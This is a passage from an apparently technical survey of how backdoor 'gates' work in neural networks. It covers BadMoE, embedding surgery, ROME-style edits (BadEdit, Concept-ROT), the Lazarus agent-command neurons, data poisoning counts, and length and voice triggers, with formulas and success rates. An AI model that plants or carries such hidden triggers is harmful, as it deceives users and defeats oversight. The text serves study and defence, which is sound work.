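Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the router selects the top two (K = 2). After rescaling, the first two experts have weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the others contribute nothing. If a trigger raises the fourth expert's score to 1.5, that expert replaces the second one and receives a weight of 0.38. Routing therefore switches unselected experts off completely (a hard gate) and weights the selected ones by their scores (a soft gate).

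#### BadMoE

*BadMoE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses this routing to build a backdoor. In principle, the attack looks for experts that a chosen task seldom uses, finds a short sequence of tokens that the router sends to them, and fine-tunes those experts to produce the payload, leaving the router unchanged. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix in place and adds the product of two much thinner trainable matrices. They also fine-tuned the attention parts of the model.

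They bound the direct effect of the altered experts. If m is the total weight α of the altered experts among those selected, and Γ is an upper limit on how much any altered expert's output has changed, then the direct change in the layer's output is at most Γm. When m = 0, the altered experts have no direct effect. Raising m makes a large change possible but does not guarantee the payload. The bound leaves out any effect of the fine-tuned attention.

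The tests covered three models (Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE) and six combinations of dataset and payload, with 1% of the training examples poisoned. The payload was a fixed wrong label, a fixed insult at the start of the answer, or a refusal. The attack success rate was above 98% in 14 of the 18 cases. It was lowest for classifying emotions in tweets, at 61.6% for Mixtral, 76.3% for OLMoE and 92.6% for DeepSeek-MoE. Performance on clean inputs stayed close to that of models fine-tuned without poisoned examples.

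Across 2,464 clean inputs, including program code, long documents and 15 languages, the payload leaked once for DeepSeek-MoE and never for the other two models. These inputs came from standard benchmarks and were not chosen to resemble the triggers, so the test provides little evidence about inputs that almost match a trigger.

The altered experts are necessary for the payload to appear. Wang and colleagues restored these experts' original weights and ran 200 triggered inputs through each model. The payload, which had appeared on at least 98% of the inputs, now appeared on none. Doing the same to other experts made no difference.

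They also forced 200 clean inputs through the altered experts, and the payload never appeared. Routing is therefore only part of the gate, just as the routing weight α is only one factor in g in the gate equation. The experts must also respond to the trigger itself, or to changes that the fine-tuned attention makes when the trigger is present. In DeepSeek-MoE, one altered expert's typical output size was about 15 times larger on triggered prompts than on clean ones, counting only tokens routed to it.

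The choice of rarely used experts also matters less than one would expect from the design. When the most frequently used experts were altered instead, the success rate was still 84.5% to 100%, depending on the model and task. In another test, two altered OLMoE experts were seldom active on the target task but were the most active experts on an unrelated summarisation task. The quality of the summaries did not fall, and the trigger still worked on 499 of 500 inputs from the target task. Fine-tuning every expert in the layer with an ordinary fixed trigger also gave success rates of 98% on Mixtral and 100% on OLMoE. BadMoE shows that an attacker can confine the necessary changes to a few experts, but a mixture-of-experts model can learn a backdoor without this kind of routing.

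Wang and colleagues tested removing rarely used experts as a defence. This reduced the attack success rate to zero but also made the models much less useful. Mixtral's average score for helpful answers, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 5.89 to 3.27, and OLMoE's score for summaries fell from 31.6 to 5.9. Experts that one task seldom uses are evidently important for others. A gentler method, which redirected tokens away from the least-used experts in each layer, reduced the attack success rate to 18% for Mixtral and 0.5% for OLMoE, with smaller but still noticeable losses in quality.

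### Adapters that a token switches on openly

IBM's Activated LoRA (2025) also puts a module behind a token-controlled switch, but for a documented purpose. An ordinary LoRA adapter changes how the model processes the whole conversation. To switch one on partway through, the model has to process all the earlier text again. Activated LoRA applies the adapter only from a specified invocation sequence onwards. At position t, a weight matrix W with an adapter gives

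W h_t + g_t B A h_t

where h_t is the vector at that position and A and B are the adapter's two thin matrices. The gate g_t is 0 before the invocation sequence and 1 from its start. Earlier positions use only W, so the model can reuse the attention data it has already stored for them. A developer could use this to have a model check one of its own answers with a specialised adapter and then return to the ordinary conversation.

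In this design, the serving software turns the adapter on only when it finds an exact sequence of tokens, so it needs no trained detector or threshold. The sequence is listed with the adapter, so anyone can run the model with and without the sequence and measure what the adapter does. A user who does not know BadMoE's trigger cannot make that comparison.

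## Gates written into existing weights

Someone who can edit a trained model's weights can build a gate without adding components, so inspecting the computation graph does not reveal it. The smallest such edit changes one row of one matrix.

### One row of the embedding matrix

A language model keeps its token embeddings in a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Suppose someone adds a vector d to the row for one rare token. The residual stream at each position then starts from

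e + g d

where e is the original embedding of the token at that position, and g is 1 if it is the rare token and 0 otherwise. The table lookup is itself the gate. It is a hard gate with no threshold to choose and no noise to tolerate, because a token either matches the row or doesn't. If the rare token is absent, every number in the calculation is the same as before, and so is the output. If it is present, the unchanged later layers turn d into the payload.

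In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) edited BERT's weights directly before training it further. They chose rare strings such as "cf" as triggers and replaced each trigger's embedding with the average embedding of ten words that indicate the target label, such as words of praise for the label "positive". They called this embedding surgery. They then trained the whole model on poisoned examples and fine-tuned it on clean data, as an unsuspecting user would.

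Under demanding fine-tuning settings, surgery alone made the model label 30–39% of negative film-review sentences as positive, compared with 6% for an unaltered model. Surgery followed by the poisoned training raised this to 50–63%. The weak result for surgery alone is not surprising, since adding one word of praise to a harshly negative sentence usually leaves it negative.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, showed that a better vector makes the other changes unnecessary. They froze all of BERT's roughly 110 million weights except the 768 in the trigger's embedding row, then used gradient descent to find the row that most reliably produced the target label. On the same film-review sentences, the attack succeeded 100% of the time and clean accuracy stayed at 92.55%.

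The attack does not need examples of the task. Fitted only on ordinary Wikipedia text, it succeeded between 98.6% and 100% of the time on three sets of reviews. Retraining all of BERT's weights on the same text instead reduced clean accuracy on one set of film reviews from 93.6% to 50.1%, which is no better than guessing. Editing one row avoids this damage because the unrelated text can affect only the trigger.

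According to Yang and colleagues, predictions on inputs without the trigger remain exactly the same. But measured accuracy fell slightly in some tests, for example from 97.03% to 97.00% on 400,000 Amazon reviews, a net loss of about 120 correct answers. Since predictions on inputs without the trigger cannot change, the most likely explanation is that some reviews already contained it. The five candidate triggers included "mb", which is also an abbreviation for megabytes.

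The payload can fail even when the gate opens reliably. One vector, fitted on sentences averaging ten words, worked on only 73% of Amazon reviews, which average 78 words. The edit adds the same d however long the text is, and a longer review contains more evidence for its true label. The method is also limited to single tokens. The row for "security" cannot distinguish "social security" from "national security", and an edited row for a common word would open the gate all the time.

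#### Models with shared embeddings

The guarantee for clean inputs fails if a model uses the same matrix for its input embeddings and for its final conversion to logits, as GPT-2 does. In such a model, the logit of token t is

e_t · h

where e_t is the token's row and h is the normalised residual stream at the final position. Adding d to the trigger's row therefore changes that token's logit by d · h on every input, even when the trigger is absent.

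The effect can be very small. Suppose the model gives the trigger a probability of one in a million after some ordinary sentence. If d · h is 3, the probability rises to about 20 in a million, and all the other probabilities shrink by about 0.002%. If d · h is 10, it rises to about 2.2%, and the rare string begins to appear in ordinary text. The classifiers in these experiments avoid the problem because they use a separate final layer that scores labels instead of tokens.

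### Hand-set neurons in image classifiers

An image classifier has no lookup table for its inputs, and every image has a value at every pixel, so the classifier can recognise a trigger only through a calculation over several pixels. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) built such calculations from neurons that compute AND, OR and NOT. They set the weights of trained networks directly instead of training them on poisoned data.

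Writing a gate into a trained network is harder than writing one into a blank network because the trained network's neurons are already in use. The method therefore depends on finding neurons that the network can spare. Hong and colleagues set individual neurons to zero, measured how much accuracy fell, and used those that made little or no difference. In convolutional networks, they could alter about 90% of the individual filters with an accuracy loss of less than 5%.

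A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image, computing a weighted sum at each position. It responds most strongly to a patch that matches its pattern. For example, if white pixels are +1 and black pixels are −1, a 2×2 filter with weights of +1 and −1 in a checkerboard arrangement gives 4 on the matching checkerboard and 0 on a plain patch or a straight vertical edge. Replacing an expendable filter with a copy of the trigger's pattern therefore produces a rough first detector.

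Later layers have to sharpen this signal. Suppose each of ten neurons averages 0 on clean images and 1 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of about 1 in both cases. A threshold of 0.5 on one neuron misclassifies about 31% of images. The sum of all ten neurons has an average of 0 on clean images and 10 on triggered ones, but its standard deviation is only about 3.2 if the neurons vary independently, so a threshold of 5 misclassifies about 6%. An attacker can turn many poor detectors into a good one by giving such neurons larger weights in the next layer and repeating this through the network. A bias then brings the typical clean value down to zero, and large weights in the final layer connect the detector to the target label.

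Hong and colleagues tested the attack on four image datasets and four network architectures. The attack success rate was at least 96% in every case they reported, and accuracy fell by at most about 3 percentage points. They used 50 to 250 sample images, whereas the poisoning attacks they compared it with altered 5% to 20% of the training set. The edits took a few minutes on simple networks and about an hour on the largest.

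These figures leave out some failures. The results table has blanks where a trigger did not suit the images or where neither hand-editing nor poisoning worked, and one of the larger networks has a result for only one of the four trigger types. In several cases, including all the tests on faces, the researchers also adjusted the trigger's pattern to suit the network. A gate is easier to build for a pattern the network already distinguishes well than for one chosen in advance.

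### Editing an MLP as a key-value store

Language models offer another way to edit a gate, which researchers first developed for changing facts. It begins with an interpretation of the MLP from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020). In this interpretation, each neuron is a small memory. Its input weights are a *key*, which matches some pattern in the text, and the vector it adds to the residual stream is a *value*. The layer's output is

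Σ a_i v_i

where a_i is the activation of neuron i and v_i is its value (plus a constant in models with biases). *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes the layer in these terms.

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the method introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), uses the same terms slightly differently. The key k is the whole list of activations in the layer, and the value is W k, where W is the layer's second matrix. Each edit pairs one key, k*, such as the activations at the name of a city, with a new value, v*, that makes the model give a different answer about that city.

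#### The rank-one update

The edited matrix is

W' = W + (v* − W k*) uᵀ

u = C⁻¹k* / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)

The added part is rank-one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row. The matrix C records which keys are common in ordinary text. *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024) explains that ROME estimates C from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia and uses it to protect unrelated knowledge.

Multiplying the new matrix by an arbitrary key k gives

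W' k = W k + (uᵀk)(v* − W k*)

This is the gate equation again, with W k as the ordinary output, uᵀk as the gate g, and the fixed vector v* − W k* as the module. When k equals k*, g is 1 and the layer outputs v*. When k is orthogonal to u, g is 0 and the edit has no effect.

Suppose keys have only two numbers and k* is (0.8, 0.6). If C weights both numbers equally, an unrelated key of (1, 0) gives g = 0.8, which is almost fully open. Now suppose ordinary text mostly produces keys along the first number, so C has a weight of 16 for the first and 1 for the second. For (1, 0), g then falls to 0.125, but for (0, 1) it rises from 0.6 to 1.5. The update protects common inputs partly by moving the leakage to rare ones, where a test on typical text is least likely to find it.

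This gate has no threshold, and g can be negative or greater than 1. It can still be selective because k is the output of the MLP's non-linear function, which reduces many of k's entries to near zero. Unrelated keys may also overlap very little when they have thousands of entries instead of two.

ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Editing "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" does not affect "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle". The method can also be applied to models other than transformers, because any linear transformation can serve as a key-value store. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied it to Mamba, a language model with a different architecture.

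#### From facts to triggers

Li, Li and colleagues (2024; not the DeepPayload group) treated a backdoor in *BadEdit* as one more association to edit, with the trigger as the key and the payload as the value. A single key proved too narrow because, by the middle layers, attention has mixed information from the surrounding text into the trigger's position. The same trigger therefore produces a different key in each sentence, and a gate built for one key might hardly open for another.

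They therefore used a set of trigger keys, K_b, with a set of target values, V_b, and looked for a change Δ that makes this sum small:

‖(W + Δ)K − V‖ + ‖(W + Δ)K_b − V_b‖

The first term measures how much the edit disturbs the ordinary associations between keys K and values V. The second measures how far the triggered outputs are from their targets. The two terms compete when a trigger key resembles an ordinary one. The method solves an approximate version of this problem and spreads the change over several layers. The editing data also includes the same sentences without the trigger, paired with their correct outputs, so that the edit does not associate the payload with the rest of the sentence.

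Li and colleagues report that editing achieved success rates of up to 100% with 15 examples and about two minutes of computing. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on poisoned film-review sentences. The success rate was 73.7% with 15 sentences and 99.4% with the full set of 67,349. Both fine-tuning runs lowered the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test by at least a quarter. Much of the advantage of editing is therefore that it leaves most of the model unchanged.

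#### A concept as the trigger

*BadEdit* uses rare words and phrases as triggers. In *Concept-ROT*, Grimes, Christiani and colleagues (2025) edited models so that the trigger is a subject, such as "computer science" or "ancient civilizations", regardless of wording. When the subject is present, the edited model answers harmful questions it would otherwise refuse.

In the rank-one formula, this kind of trigger needs a vector u that lines up with the component shared by the keys of all texts on the subject. Variation between contexts, which made a single key too narrow for *BadEdit*, then matters less because the gate responds only to that component.

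A subject has no sharp boundary, which is a disadvantage for an attacker. A question about statistics may partly activate the features for computer science, and if the gate opens, it is unclear whether that counts as success or leakage. Ordinary users will also open the gate by accident whenever they discuss the subject, but they might not notice, since the payload affects only requests that the model would normally refuse.

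### Reprogramming dormant neurons

An *agent* is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model writes. A payload for an agent has to be exact, because the software will reject a command with one wrong token. Zeng and colleagues note that edits like those in *BadEdit* lose control over the exact wording as the payload gets longer. Their method, Lazarus, assigns one neuron to each token of the payload. They credit the central idea to Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, which they say found it autonomously in February 2026.

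Lazarus overwrites the vectors that detect (w_gate), scale (w_up) and write (w_down) in a few gated neurons of the last MLP. It chooses *dormant neurons*, whose suppression barely changes the model's predictions on clean inputs. Zeng and colleagues measured this effect directly because a neuron with small weights is not necessarily dormant, and suppressing several individually harmless neurons together may matter. They could suppress 128 neurons at once in the last layer of two models with little average change in predictions, which is more than the six or seven neurons a short payload needs.

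The last layer is a convenient place for such a gate. By then, the earlier layers have processed the trigger, and attention has brought information about it to the position where the model predicts the next token. The neuron's output also goes almost directly to the logits, so no later layer can weaken it.

#### One neuron per token

If the payload is the harmless phrase "je ne sais", with one token per word, three neurons can produce it in sequence. The first neuron's gate opens when the trigger is in the text and the payload has not started, and its w_down raises the logit of "je". The second neuron's gate opens when the trigger is present and "je" has just appeared, and the neuron raises the logit of "ne". The third responds to the trigger followed by "je ne" and raises the logit of "sais". Each gate is an AND of the trigger and the payload so far, so the neurons activate one after another.

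In the version that Zeng and colleagues derive by formula, w_gate and w_up are the same vector, so both produce the same weighted sum, z. The neuron multiplies w_down by SiLU(z) z, which is about 64 when z is 8, 0.48 when z is −2 and 0.02 when z is −8. This factor is never negative, so a nearly closed gate always leaks slightly towards the payload. In the earlier example, the leak was in the opposite direction because w_up · h stayed positive. An optional second stage adjusts the same vectors by gradient descent, partly to reduce such leaks.

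#### What the gate can detect

A neuron of this kind works only if a weighted sum of the numbers in h can separate triggered inputs from clean ones. Zeng and colleagues checked this with linear probes, which are classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a model's internal values. When the trigger was a string that appeared while the agent was working, the probes identified it accurately on new tasks after training on only a few examples. The probes needed more examples when the trigger was a phrase in the user's request.

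A successful probe is more relevant to this gate than to most circuits, because the probe and the gate are both weighted sums of almost the same numbers. For most circuits, a successful probe would not show that the model can use the information.

However, the probes may have detected more than the trigger. Zeng and colleagues trained other probes on text that stopped just before the trigger, and they still performed better than chance. Strings such as "credit card" tend to appear in particular kinds of task, so the preceding text helps predict them. A gate fitted on the same data could learn to respond partly to the kind of task.

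#### Measured success

Zeng and colleagues tested three models. For two of them, they report how success depends on the number of recorded agent sessions used to fit the neurons:

| Model | Neurons edited | Sessions used for fitting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

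The edit changes fewer than one in 1,700 of the more than 12,000 neurons in the Nemotron model's last layer. Only 7 of the 23 sessions contained the trigger. The larger Qwen model was harder to edit. Even with about a hundred times as much data, the payload failed in about one in six cases.

The figure of 23 sessions understates the data involved. In the Nemotron tests, at least, the researchers reduced the fitting data but kept the same choice of neurons to edit and the same set for comparing 18 training configurations. An attacker with only 23 sessions in total would not have had the larger sets used for those two steps, and might have done worse.

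The success rates come from recorded sessions. The researchers gave the model each recorded text and the payload tokens so far, and checked whether it predicted the next token. If a model predicts every payload token correctly in this test and always writes its most probable token, it would also write the whole payload at that point. But agents often choose tokens with some randomness, and an agent acting freely may reach situations unlike those in the recordings. Zeng and colleagues say that tests with freely acting agents are still needed.

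The payload also has to match the format that the agent's software expects. In a separate test, a single edit to the Qwen model had to produce the same command in different formats. It succeeded in 74.8% and 26.2% of cases for two agent programs whose formats were used to fit the edit, and in 40.0% for a third whose format was not. The method is therefore much less reliable when an attacker doesn't know which software will run the model.

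The payload never appeared on clean inputs. For one trigger in the Nemotron model, this test covered 2,169 sessions, so a leakage rate above about 0.14% is unlikely on similar inputs. Most of these inputs came from coding tasks and standard question sets, so the result is less informative about inputs that closely resemble the trigger.

### The access these edits need

All these edits require either permission to change the stored weights or a way to get someone to use a changed copy, but not access to the computer that will run the model. Model-sharing sites are an obvious way to distribute changed copies. In *Position: Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that people can upload and download altered models without any verification. In a 2023 public demonstration cited by Zeng and colleagues, researchers at Mithril Security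 edited a six-billion-parameter model to give one false answer and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Its scores on standard benchmarks remained normal.

A company that trains its own models is also exposed if an employee, or an intruder with a stolen account, can modify its stored weights. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that Microsoft, where Zeng and colleagues did the work, has not observed attackers using Lazarus.

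## Gates learned from training examples

The edits in the previous section set a gate's weights directly. With poisoning, ordinary training sets them.

### The poisoning objective

When a developer trains a model on a mixture of clean and triggered examples, training minimises a loss with two parts. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, write it as

L(θ) = E_clean[ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ] + λ E_trig[ ℓ(f_θ(x′), y′) ]

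Here θ is the set of all the model's weights, and ℓ measures the error on one example. The first part is the average error on clean inputs x with their normal outputs y. The second is the average error on triggered inputs x′, with the payload y′ treated as the correct output. λ sets how much the second part counts. Someone who only contributes data can't set λ directly, but the share of poisoned examples has the same effect. If 1% of the examples are poisoned, λ is about 0.01.

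The formula has no term for a gate, but one forms because a model that ignores the trigger cannot do well on both parts. Suppose that 1% of the examples are triggered and otherwise look like the clean ones. A model that ignores the trigger does best by giving the payload a probability of 1% on every input, which leaves an error of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, on each triggered example. A model that detects the trigger can reduce that error almost to zero without doing worse on clean examples. A model could instead memorise the triggered examples one by one, but they all share the trigger, so each of them strengthens the same connection between trigger and payload.

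A small version of the English–French example shows why this connection is cheap to learn. Let z be the French logit minus the English one, with

z = b + w t

where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. At the start b is −4 and w is 0, so French has a probability p of 1.8% on every input. After each triggered example that continues in French, gradient descent with a learning rate of η changes w by

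Δw = η t (1 − p)

On clean examples t is 0, so w doesn't change. Clean examples do push b back down if it rises, because a higher b makes French more likely in English text. The gate therefore learns the trigger mostly through w. If b stays at −4 and η is 0.1, about 50 triggered examples raise p to 50% and about 150 raise it to 90%, no matter how many clean examples come in between.

This works only if the trigger is rare in clean text. A clean example that contains the trigger changes w by −ηp, in the opposite direction to a poisoned one. Training settles when p equals the share of trigger-containing examples that end in the payload. With 250 poisoned documents, that share is 98% if the trigger is a string that appears in five clean documents, and 0.1% if it is a common word that appears in 250,000 clean documents.

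Real networks have few weights that only the trigger affects. One example is the trigger token's embedding row, in models that don't reuse the embedding matrix for their output. Most other weights also process clean inputs, so clean data could matter more than it does here.

### How many poisoned documents a model needs

Souly and colleagues measured the effect of clean data on a large scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's text. They ran each combination three times,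 producing 72 models.

The attack aimed to make the models write gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the models' output with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

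The count could have stayed nearly the same for two reasons. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution by more clean text. Or the clean text may hardly dilute the trigger, as in the example with w. The extra runs favour the second explanation, at least over a limited range, because models of the same size were about equally vulnerable whether they trained on half or double the usual amount of text.

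A second experiment used the switch from English to German. The researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued training it on data that was 0.1% to 5% poisoned. The attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. But when they packed many poisoned samples into each batch, the attack needed more of them to succeed. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. This seems plausible, since common training methods limit how far a weight moves in one step, so ten poisoned samples in the same batch may have little more effect than one.

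They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only if the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, but the added examples were harmless instructions. The model also learned to refuse harmful requests without the trigger, and the number of these examples always matched the number of poisoned ones. The refusal examples train the model most directly against the payload, and the experiment did not test what happens when they far outnumber the poisoned examples.

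For each model size, the smallest number of poisoned documents that suffices lies somewhere between 100 and 250, so it could differ between sizes by a factor of up to 2.5 without showing up in these results. A large difference is less likely, because the attack took hold at similar stages of training. Gibberish is an easy payload, since almost any random output counts as a success. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour, such as harmful actions by an agent in specific situations, may need more data. They did not give the poisoned models the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, so the results do not show whether the backdoors would survive it. In the language-switching test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

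### Input length as the trigger

The value t in the example can stand for any property that a network can compute from its input. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) used the length of the text. They poisoned the training data with ordinary news articles of a certain length, labelled with the wrong topic. The trigger was a length above a threshold, within a range or equal to an exact number of tokens. In four language models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on more than 96% of inputs of the right length. An unpoisoned Gemma model gave the target label to 25% of such inputs, the rate expected with four topics. In a separate test, 90 poisoned samples gave an average success rate of 91%, though this varied considerably between runs.

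Length differs from a rare string because ordinary training data already contains texts of every length with correct labels. Wen and colleagues added clean examples that met the length condition and measured how much they weakened the attack:

| Trigger | Success with 20 conflicting examples | Success with 100 conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| At least a certain length | 98.0% | 94.9% |
| Within a range of lengths | 98.1% | 86.7% |
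| Exactly one length | 96.9% | 78.1% |

The exact-length trigger degraded most, possibly because all its conflicting examples have the same length as the poisoned ones, while those for a threshold trigger are spread over many lengths. The exact-length figures correspond to 31 and 25 inputs out of 32, so the test may have been small.

#### The signal that carries length

No token states how long a text is, so the gate needs another signal. Most current language models encode position by rotating pairs of numbers in the attention calculation, a method called RoPE. For one such pair, the attention score between positions i and j is proportional to

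cos((i − j)ω + φ)

where ω is a fixed speed of rotation and φ depends on the two tokens. Adding 40 to every position leaves i − j unchanged. Doubling every position number doubles it, as if the tokens were twice as far apart.

Wen and colleagues used this to test a Gemma model with a threshold of 90 tokens. They took texts of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position numbers:

| Position numbers | Inputs given the target label |
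|---|---|
| Unchanged | 24.2% |
| Increased by 40 or 80 | 24.2% |
| Doubled | 81.7% |
| Tripled | 100% |

When the position numbers were tripled, even a 30-token text covered about 90 positions, so all the inputs should have opened the gate, and they did. Adding 50 filler tokens that the attention heads ignored had no effect. These results are good causal evidence that the model responds to the distances between the tokens it attends to rather than to the length of the input.

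It doesn't identify the heads or neurons that do the calculation. Wen and colleagues also trained linear probes at each layer to separate long texts from short ones. In the backdoored model, the probes scored a perfect 1.0 at every layer, where 0.5 is chance. In a clean model, the score fell to 0.90 by the last layer. The backdoored model therefore preserves information about length that the clean one partly loses, but a probe cannot show that the gate uses this information. The task was also fairly easy, because the long texts had at least 90 tokens and the short ones at most 65.

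#### A soft boundary

The learned threshold is gradual. In another test, the payload was to repeat the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. The intended threshold was 64 tokens, but the payload appeared in 15% of cases at 60 tokens, 75% at 65 and all cases at 67. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the position signal, which changes only gradually from one length to the next.

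The model also repeated system prompts it had not seen in training, including random strings, although it copied those less reliably. So it had learned from the poisoned examples to copy whatever the system prompt contained, rather than to output a fixed text.

A conversation can also set off a length trigger without anyone planning it. Wen and colleagues simulated conversations with a model trained to send out the chat history once a conversation grew long. The model produced the unwanted command in 1% of conversations below 500 tokens and in 78% of those above 700, although only 32 conversations were that long. Every user with a long conversation is likely to see the payload, so an attacker would find it hard to keep secret for long.

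### A speaker's voice as the trigger

The speaker backdoors of Krčo and colleagues work because information about who is speaking is available to a speech recogniser, even though transcribing words does not obviously require it. The researchers first trained the model to tell 251 speakers apart alongside its normal task, then trained it on poisoned recordings of the target speaker and clean recordings of others.

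Whisper-medium produced the fixed-phrase payload on 90.2% of new recordings of the first target. For four other people, the average was between 50% and 68%, so some voices work much better as triggers than others.

The first phase was not needed to achieve a high success rate with a fixed phrase. With the same total amount of training, the success rate was 84.9% without it and 83.5% with it. But leaving it out raised the leakage rate from zero to 2.5% and caused more transcription errors. The first phase mattered more for a payload that depended on the speaker's words, which reversed the meaning of sentences by adding or removing a "not". This worked in 35.0% of cases with the first phase and 12.6% without it.

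The signal is probably speaker identity in the last layers of the encoder, the part of the recogniser that turns sound into internal vectors. A linear probe detected the target speaker with about 98% accuracy whether or not the model had gone through the first phase, so the probe's accuracy does not explain why the two models behave differently.

Krčo and colleagues also used *activation patching*, which means copying an internal value from one run of a model into another to measure its causal effect. They chose 16 recordings on which the two-phase model produced the payload and the one-phase model did not. When they copied the values of a single late encoder layer from the two-phase model into the one-phase model, the payload appeared on 12 of the 16. Copying in the other direction removed the payload.

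Copying a whole layer gives stronger evidence than a probe, and it shows that the late encoder layers carry whatever opens the gate. Krčo and colleagues go further and describe the direction that represents the target's identity as causally necessary. But the test copies everything in the layer, so it does not isolate identity from other changes that training made to the encoder. Patching only that direction would test their claim better.

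### Two conditions at once

A backdoor can also require two conditions together, but training does not always teach the model to require both. Wen and colleagues combined their length threshold with a rare token at the start of the text. The training data included 300 examples with only the token and 300 with only the length, all with correct outputs. The token alone still partly opened the gate. The model relied too much on the token because it is the same in every example and easy to detect, while length is a gradual signal. Adding more clean examples with lengths just below the threshold largely fixed this.

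The second condition can also be something a user does to the model. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) attacked image classifiers that users adapt by visual prompt learning. The user leaves the downloaded model's weights unchanged and trains a border of pixels to put around every image. A fixed table then maps some of the model's original classes to the classes of the new task. For example, a model that distinguishes 1,000 kinds of object can then sort images into ten new classes.

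The attacker has to prepare for a border that does not exist yet. Yang and colleagues therefore alternate between two steps. They first train a border themselves, as the user would, on images similar to the user's. They then keep that border fixed and train the model on a loss with three parts:

ℓ = γ ℓ_triggered + β ℓ_clean + α ℓ_original

The first part trains the model to produce the payload on triggered images from the new task, the second maintains accuracy on clean images from that task, and the third maintains accuracy on the model's original task. The weights γ, β and α balance the three parts.

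On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the backdoor attack succeeded on 98.66% of triggered images once the model had a border. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, the trigger alone produced the target class in 0.10% of cases in one test, the same as in a clean model. The attack depends on a reasonable guess about the user's task. In one case with very different stand-in images, the trigger still worked, but the adapted model was almost useless for the user's task.

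The simplest internal explanation is an AND, in which some neurons respond only when the effects of the border and the trigger are both present. But the success rates measure only the output, so part of the second condition could instead be outside the network, in the translation table, which discards most of the original classes. If the trigger raises the target's score slightly, that may not be enough to beat the correct class among 1,000 classes, but it may be enough among the ten that remain. Testing the border and the table separately would help distinguish these explanations.

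*Dormant Backdoor*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, describes a related attack that uses ordinary fine-tuning as the second condition. The attacker simulates some steps of fine-tuning and chooses the starting weights so that such steps will complete the backdoor. Across five image collections, the trigger worked less than 1% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 99% afterwards, so testers who tried the correct trigger before fine-tuning would see almost no effect. Because fine-tuning changes the weights rather than the input, there is no input pattern for a gate to detect as the second condition.

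### Secret phrases used openly

Developers can use the same training to control their own models. In 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues studied password-locked models, which show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li and colleagues tested several such uses, putting a trigger phrase in the system prompt, where the model's owner controls it. In one use, access control, the model gives a privileged answer if the phrase is present and otherwise gives a disclaimer or refers the user elsewhere. In another, a safety prefix makes the model refuse harmful requests.

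They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 200 clean and 200 triggered examples for each use. The safety prefix worked in every test, with a leakage rate of at most 2%. The access phrase worked every time in three models and 82% of the time in Gemma-2-9B, and it never leaked. For two of the models, 10 to 20 triggered examples were nearly enough. This is far fewer than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used, but these models trained four times on a small set of examples, and the trigger was not mixed in with billions of other tokens.

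A secret phrase offers some protection against people who can only send messages to the model. If only the exact phrase opens the gate, four random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 are too hard to guess, because there are 10²⁰ possibilities. But learned gates often respond to similar inputs too. Someone might also get the locked answer without the phrase, for example by asking in a different way, because the knowledge is still in the model. The leakage tests don't cover these attacks, since they only measure how often the gate opens by accident.

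The phrase also has to stay secret, because anyone who sees it in the training data or the system prompt can use it. The *MetaBackdoor* experiments show that a compromised model can repeat its system prompt word for word. To replace a leaked phrase, the owner has to retrain the model.

People who have the weights can also leave out a safety prefix, or train the model further until it gives the locked answers without the phrase. Later training can also damage the gate by accident. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned their models again, training on general instructions mostly preserved the triggered behaviour, but training on computer code weakened it in some cases. If an access-control gate weakens, authorised users lose their access, which is inconvenient but safe, whereas with a weakened safety prefix the model starts to answer requests that it should refuse. In some models, the safety behaviour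 was more sensitive to later training than the other uses.

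## Gate circuits found inside trained language models

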